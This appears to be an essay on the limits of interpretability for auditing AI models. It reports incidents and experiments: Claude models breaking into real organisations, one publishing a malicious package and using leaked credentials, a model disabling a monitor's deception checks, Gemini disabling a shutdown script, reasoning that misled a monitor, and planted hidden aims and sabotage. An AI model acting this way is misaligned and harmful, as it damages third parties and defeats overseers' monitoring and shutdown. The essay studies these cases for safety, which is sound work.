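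The original lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions in the training text had been corrupting the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still doesn't show which of the words it lists the model accepts.

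### Conscious experience

Belief and intention are connected to what a system does, but conscious experience may not be. Many philosophers, including David Chalmers, hold that even a complete description of a system's mechanism would leave open whether it experiences anything. If they are right, interpretability can't settle the question for language models. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience, but argue that some information in the model resembles what psychologists call consciously accessible information, because the model can report it, reason with it and use it flexibly. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache defend the functionalist view that being conscious of something is just a matter of its entering a "global workspace", which makes it available throughout the system. They think the apparent mystery will disappear once scientists explain this processing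 in enough detail. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept Gurnee and colleagues' findings as evidence that the model has this kind of access to information, but remain highly uncertain about experience, which might require living cells or a body. More detailed measurements could show how closely a model resembles a global workspace, but the two sides would still disagree about whether that is enough for experience.

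### What did Claude Mythos 5 believe?

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It attributed the break-ins largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of a simulation. In a longer assessment published that September, which also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic said it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

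The most serious case, which is separate from the attack in AISI's test, involved Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's system. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning throughout, the model mostly described the internet as simulated.

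Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

Part of the gap may have been reasonable, because the copies had not read that the exercise was a simulation. Suppose reading this justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic result was four times as likely on the real internet. After one such result, the odds would still be about 25 to 1. After four independent results, they would be $99/4^4 \approx 0.4$ to 1, and the real internet would be more likely. The results weren't fully independent, since a careful simulation would get many details right at once. But the model received hundreds of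 them and never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

Anthropic then replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to uploading the package. With stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

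This is good evidence of recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The definition concerns what the model does, so we can apply it without knowing what the model believed. An agent that continues while writing that the target may be real is reckless whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense.

The model's beliefs are less clear. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the plan, in about 15% by action 250, and in almost none when it published the package around action 1,400. The model may have known the risk and talked itself out of it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question may also lead a model to draw conclusions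 it had not drawn while acting.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said there was no risk. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That follows only if the model had the same belief both times. It may have changed its mind, or it may have had no settled belief and produced each answer to suit the latest question. The second possibility fits the finding that a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came right before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

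The internal evidence didn't resolve this. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model described its environment as simulated, an NLA's text suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic reports no comparison figure, so we can't tell how often the NLA would have produced such text anyway. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. In 4% of the answers in which the model denied causing harm, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this could also have an innocent explanation, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic considers the internal evidence weak and trusts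 the written reasoning and follow-up answers more, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents, was easier to interpret. When asked about its target, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. In replays, extra evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with the company's site, which stayed at just under 70%. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. Assuming that the model believed it had permission therefore predicts its behaviour well, which is enough to count as a belief on Dennett's account. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none, so on the causal account the belief was shallow at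 best.

Anthropic did not find that Claude had tried to conceal evidence of its actions or pursued a goal beyond its task in any of the four incidents. It also did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about what the evidence showed. But the reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

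## Can an examination show that something is absent?

As the monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning shows, a nearly clean report can come from a search that missed a great deal.

A single confirmed finding is much stronger evidence than a failure to find anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which someone asks a model to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The model stops the crashes by making the functions that look for deception return empty results. Anyone can read the edited code and confirm that this model sometimes disables a safety monitor. Ten thousand harmless transcripts from a second model would not establish that the second model never does this.

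To show that a mechanism is absent, researchers need either a complete account of the network or a search that would probably have found the mechanism. A complete account is possible for very small networks. The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to pick the largest of four numbers have only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all to check for forbidden outputs. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this, and the features that researchers extract from them leave some of the activity unexplained, so a harmful mechanism could be in the unexplained part.

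### Nanda's argument

Researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it. Neel Nanda makes this point in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), and asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99% to rule deception out. Some researchers had hoped that interpretability would provide the assurance that behavioural tests can't, because a capable deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. Nanda once accepted this argument, but now objects that it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

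Nanda claims that no current line of research will make safeguards highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He isn't very confident, because he is forecasting research, and he says he can't predict what thousands of AI systems working on interpretability might achieve.

In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader replied in 2025 that no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered, though explanations have improved since. According to a third comment, there would still be a difficulty at 99.9%, because the understood part would consist of a huge number of small, sensible rules,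 and nobody would know what they might do in combination.

In October 2026, Nanda gave the example, reported by Hindustan Times, of neurons for pointed objects and socks that together serve a harmful plan. Checking every neuron separately would not rule out such a plan. Researchers can work backwards from a harmful action to the neurons that contributed to it, but they have no action to start from when they are checking that no harmful plan exists.

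### The value of a clean result

Suppose that a share $p$ of models have a hidden harmful aim. An audit detects a share $d$ of those models and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model is harmful after it passes the audit is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are harmful, so $p$ is 10%. An audit that detects 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones passes 20 harmful models and 855 harmless ones. Of the models that pass, $20/875 \approx 2.3\%$ are harmful. If the audit detects only 30% of harmful models, it passes 70 of them, and $70/925 \approx 7.6\%$ of those that pass are harmful. An auditor who believed the detection rate was 80% when it was 30% would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about three.

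Even the weaker audit is informative when it flags a model. It flags 30 harmful models and 45 harmless ones, so a flag raises the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to 40%, whereas a clean result lowers it only to 7.6%.

The probability that a model is harmful before the audit matters as much as the audit, and nobody knows that probability for a real model. After a clean result from the better audit, the chance that a model is harmful is 17% if half of all models are harmful, but only 0.2% if one in a hundred is.

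Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect methods to use together, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said the field needs many different methods that each add some confidence. OpenAI takes a similar approach. It accepts that it can't test a model in every situation, so it combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for failures.

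The calculation supports this reply if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose five audits each detect 30% of harmful models, independently. A model that passes all five has a 2.4% chance of being harmful, which is almost as low as after the single 80% audit, though about 23% of harmless models fail at least one of the five. If the audits always agree, however, the last four add nothing, and the chance remains 7.6%. Behavioural tests may make the same mistakes as one another, because a model that recognises one of them as a test may recognise the others too.

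### Audits with something to find

Researchers estimate a detection rate by planting an aim in a model and asking auditors who don't know the aim to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these and to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the hidden aim.

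Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch sabotage by a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

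The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so their conclusion covers only overt sabotage by current Claude models.

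*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder blind game at the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. At first, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

Games this small can't measure a detection rate. An audit that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still find three out of three about 5% of the time, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. An audit that falsely flags 78% of harmless models would still pass two out of two about 5% of the time.

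AI auditors make larger experiments possible. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues later built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They used four combinations of training methods to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model in 16 runs with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

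The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Success also depended on how the team had trained the audited models. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

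Every model in this benchmark had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. This matters if people use such scores to improve auditors. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that auditors rewarded for concerning findings learned to make them up. Changing the reward helped, but the auditors also had to be trained on models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low.

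### What internal access added

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools that use a model's internals, and all of them did worse overall than the best behavioural tool. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

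A tool can also reveal the right clue without the investigator recognising it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. SAEs did help with another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, although two behavioural tools reached 15. A failed audit may therefore be due to the investigator, and a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

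In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked when access to a model's internals reveals what people couldn't learn by questioning it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the others.

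When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, which is when auditors most need internal access, the best internal tools improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. SAEs and circuit-tracing methods gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly reflected which facts were present and what their values were.

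Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into paragraphs, did better than other internal tools in a new audit of the model with the invented Oxford study. Earlier internal tools had succeeded by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to its training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld that data, AI auditors with an NLA still found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports a rate below 3% without NLAs, even when auditors had other internal tools. Even with an NLA, the auditors missed the aim in at least 85% of attempts.

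The table puts some of these success rates into the formula, with a starting probability of 10% and false alarms at 5%.

| Audit | Success rate | Probability of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat alone | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest training, all tools | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA without training data | 12–15% | 9.0–9.3% |

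These percentages are only illustrative, because the false-alarm rate is an assumption and success meant identifying the planted behaviour or aim. In practice, an auditor who noticed a problem without identifying it could still delay a release.

### Do planted aims resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow topic, and this can leave obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "Culinary", even though the text was unrelated to cakes. An AI auditor that saw these differences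 identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as auditors that could only chat with the models. An aim that developed gradually during varied training might leave no such trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects detection. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Their main detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the team worked the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages, which is closer to how a natural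 quirk might arise. At that lower rate, if the oracle found no quirk, the probability that one was present would fall only from 10% to 9.4%.

Minder and colleagues had found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing less reliable. In eight comparisons, it clearly reduced the oracle's success twice, increased it twice and made little difference in the other four. The better results also generally required an earlier copy of the model without the quirk, which the developer of a new model may not have.

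Planting a hidden rule can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that many of the models from *Pando* had lost some general ability and that their written reasoning had become unnatural. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rules. The logit lens, which converts activations into scores for possible next words, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the disappointing results in *Pando*.

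These findings don't necessarily conflict. A planted case can be unrealistic because its training was too narrow, which tends to make it easier to find, or because training damaged the model, which can make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues add that their models may be harder to catch than ones that hide their abilities by accident, because a directly trained model doesn't need to write out a plan that auditors could read. Cryptographic theory shows that some deliberately planted behaviours can be computationally undetectable, but this result doesn't cover behaviours that arise from ordinary training.

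Internal tools have also helped with natural faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which only the question had been translated into English. But anyone who received a reply in Russian could see the fault without internal tools. Researchers can count the natural faults they have found but not the ones they have missed, so they cannot directly calculate a detection rate for natural aims.

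## Could better tools or different networks remove these limits?

Auditors have to search networks that nobody designed for inspection, so one response is to train networks that are easier to read.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. After every training step, the team kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

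They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

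The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list (a list inside a list). Twenty tokens into a text, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1. But if the text with two brackets grows to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02, so this explanation predicts that the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model treat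 a flat list as nested. Predicting surprising errors on new kinds of input is a much harder test of an explanation than matching the network on the inputs used to find it.

Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the otherwise intact network and found that the model did much worse at the task. This rules out a spare copy that takes over, like neuron B in the two-neuron example, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that can do the task. The first circuit Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 passed the same check, even though a second circuit could do the task alone.

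*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models, where the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. Only nonzero weights are worth counting, because zero weights are trivially interpretable.

A network's full description can be very long even if each part is readable. If a million of a billion weights are nonzero and they follow no pattern, identifying them takes about 11.4 million bits, or about 475 pages of 3,000 characters each, not counting their values. It can also be hard to find a mechanism without knowing what to look for. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace the circuit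 without examples of the task.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A developer could use the same computers to train a much more capable dense model, though it would not be readable. The team could not keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, and better software could reduce the computation needed. But the team expects that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the abilities of the best models.

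Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. But the sparse model, like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a stand-in for the dense model, and the translation can leave things out. To save computation, the team suggests training bridged models only on important topics such as deception or refusal. Researchers could learn little from such a model about deception in situations the chosen examples didn't cover.

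### AI systems that interpret and prove

Labelling the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL by hand would take one person about 25 working years, at ten minutes per neuron. AI agents make this kind of work feasible, and Cammarata, whose neuron audit extended to models with trillions of parameters, recommends running experiments "at agentic scale". Agents also make it easier to test interpretability methods. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each set of tools, whereas the human auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' study examined five models.

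AI agents can run more checks than people can, but the number of checks needed can grow faster than any supply of agents. If each check took a second, 10,000 agents could examine all 47 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL in about 55 days, but examining every group of three would take them about 15,000 years. An AI interpreter is also a program, so results that hold for every program apply to it. It can't describe a network in fewer bits than the counting argument allows. If P ≠ NP, it also can't quickly solve every case of the hard circuit searches, though it may find a fast method for the networks that people train in practice.

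AI can also write proofs. In a machine-checked proof, every step is in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. People can rely on such a proof without reading it or trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the theorem is the claim they wanted proved. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making this kind of software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

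Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary software, partly because programmers can usually specify what their software should do, but nobody knows how to write "never deceives its user" as a formula about weights. Even when a formal statement exists, as with the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues, it may have no short proof for AI to find.

A proof about the software around a network avoids much of this difficulty. If someone proves that a sandbox never lets the program inside it write to certain files, the guarantee holds whatever the network computes. But the guarantee covers only what the proof describes, so a proof about the sandbox's code might not have prevented the configuration error that left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet.

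### Explanations too long for a person to check

Most explanations that AI systems write are in ordinary English, so no proof checker can confirm them, but a person could check a random sample. If someone checked a random sample of 300 of GPT-2 XL's neuron labels and all 300 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1%, which allows about 3,000 wrong labels across the model. That error rate may be good enough for a reference work. But if a harmful mechanism used 20 neurons, the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

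Researchers can test every label automatically by using it to make predictions, as Tigges and colleagues did when they replaced neurons' activations with values guessed from descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts such tests use and proposes trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This baseline is useful because a long explanation can sound informative while adding nothing to what anyone could guess from the text.

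A second AI could review the first one's explanations, but the two may share blind spots, and the auditors in Rosu and Wang's study learned to make up findings when their reward encouraged it. tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones because different models represent the world in similar ways. If so, people could use a trusted small model to examine an untrusted large one. The argument is weakest for concepts that only the larger model has, and those may be the ones people most need help with.

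### Two laboratories change their aims

Other researchers have stopped aiming for a complete explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including their own. In their view, most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. More capable models had also made it possible to study questions that were previously speculative.

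The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests and may have changed other things too. But the increase showed that the 0% was misleading, and researchers could find this out without understanding the whole network.

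The team's own work on SAEs in 2024 also influenced the decision. They had mostly measured how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but didn't know how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more by trying SAEs on particular tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

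The team now begins with a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that should track progress towards it. They try simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the network. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task, and the model always complied.

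Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test yet miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that, because researchers have to compare interpretability with cheaper methods that ignore a network's internals, the projects that survive are the ones that win on a metric, even if others produce more understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda's team accepts that it may miss some breakthroughs this way and wants some researchers to keep pursuing them, but thinks too many now do.

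Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

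The reasons mostly concern current models. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. It also needs to explain incidents such as the break-ins by its models, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking". According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text has been more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

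Neither laboratory's change of aim removes a limit. Both are choosing questions that an incomplete explanation can answer, which is sensible for many purposes. A monitor that catches half of the dangerous actions other monitors miss is valuable even if nobody can explain the other half. But some of the new questions are also subject to limits. Nanda wants to tell whether a model that put a security flaw in monitoring software was scheming or confused. Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos 5 and couldn't determine what the model had believed, despite having full access to it.

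### Is there a fundamental barrier?

Barez and colleagues see no fundamental barriers, and they discuss six approaches to the field, including pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are also optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that the main difficulty is complexity, not opacity, because researchers have complete access to the network and know the exact rule that changes its weights during training. They expect a theory of training that resembles physics. As evidence, they point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and to regularities that hold across many networks. For example, scaling laws predict a model's average performance from its size and the amount of training data.

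Neel Nanda, the best-known pessimist, says in the interview *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds* that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, describes Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Gao and colleagues raise the more basic possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

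Much of this disagreement comes from different goals. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions about averages. They don't think their theory should describe everything, because a complete description would be as useless as a map the size of the world. They expect the theory to fail for some small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Those exceptions matter to someone looking for a rare harmful mechanism, so the theory could achieve all its goals without providing the guarantees that Nanda thinks are out of reach.

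They also have different timescales in mind. Nanda is forecasting what researchers will achieve before AI systems become dangerous, and he and his colleagues say they can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment. That is compatible with Barez and colleagues' view that the obstacles aren't fundamental. AI interpreters could help that work succeed sooner, but the models they interpret are also improving.

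Reactions to Cammarata's essay show that people still disagree widely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks alignment can now start to become "a 'normal science'". It also quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the work merely "fine".

Optimists and pessimists about interpretability can both accept that some of a large network will remain unexplained, but they disagree about whether that part will contain anything important. Optimists expect it to be mostly trivia and noise, so that the explained part is enough to predict what a model will do. Pessimists expect some dangerous behaviour to depend on rare combinations or on computations with no short description. The usual measurements can't settle the disagreement because they are averages, which rare mechanisms hardly affect. A better test would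 be whether AI interpreters can find rare mechanisms that someone else has planted in large models, without knowing what to look for. If they kept succeeding as the models grew and the mechanisms became rarer, the optimists' case would be much stronger.

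## How should researchers state the limits of their claims?

Even when the work behind a claim about a network is sound, readers may not be able to tell from the claim that slightly different settings would have led to the opposite one. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Pravin Mahale measured how often this happens with the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses the right name to complete a sentence.

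### One task and 7,561 circuits

Mahale varied seven of the choices that anyone searching for this circuit has to make: how to score each connection, what to put in place of the activations outside the circuit, how to alter the prompts for comparison, how to measure success, where to set the threshold for success, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from published work, and Mahale registered the plan before running it. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. The search found a circuit that met the threshold in 7,561 of these and found none in the other 8,279.

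A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that dominate it. The table shows how often each of the nine possible statements came up.

| Main layers | Small circuit | Medium circuit | Large circuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

If two analysts each pick one of the successful combinations at random, the probability that their statements differ is

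$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is 7,561 and $n_c$ is the number of combinations that lead to statement $c$. This comes to 73.2%. Even the most common statement, a large circuit in early layers, covers only 41.1% of the combinations, and the runner-up is a small circuit in late layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a similar finding from neuroscience, where research groups who studied the same question with the same brain scans got different results.

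The two most common statements may be compatible, although Mahale considers them contradictory, because 74% of the small circuits were mainly in late layers and 84% of the large ones were mainly in early layers. A network's few strongest connections could be in late layers even if most of its useful connections are in early ones. The statements contradict each other when each analyst presents a circuit as *the* place where the network chooses the name.

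Size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. Holding the measure of success constant, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the original disagreement rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Holding the sample of prompts constant made almost no difference.

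The circuits contain information about the network. Pairs of them pointed to different layers 27.1% of the time, which is clearly better than the 38.2% for random circuits of equal size.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found for their own circuits in Pythia. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. This is weaker evidence against interchangeability than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time. Two circuits that give random answers will agree only by chance, whatever the network does. An analyst who noticed that a circuit was right only half the time would probably not report it, so the 73.2% may overstate how much careful analysts would disagree.

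The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, but even that wouldn't show what happens in large models.

### A rule for legal filings

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a company may put such a statement in a legal filing. The company lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and calculates $\pi^*$, the share that lead to the most common statement. The company may file that statement at tolerance $\alpha$ if

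$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

A tolerance of 20% requires at least 80% of the combinations to agree, but the GPT-2 result was only 41.1%. Mahale also wrote a simpler version for people affected by a decision. It has only two possible statements, and the more common one reached 72.9%, also below 80%.

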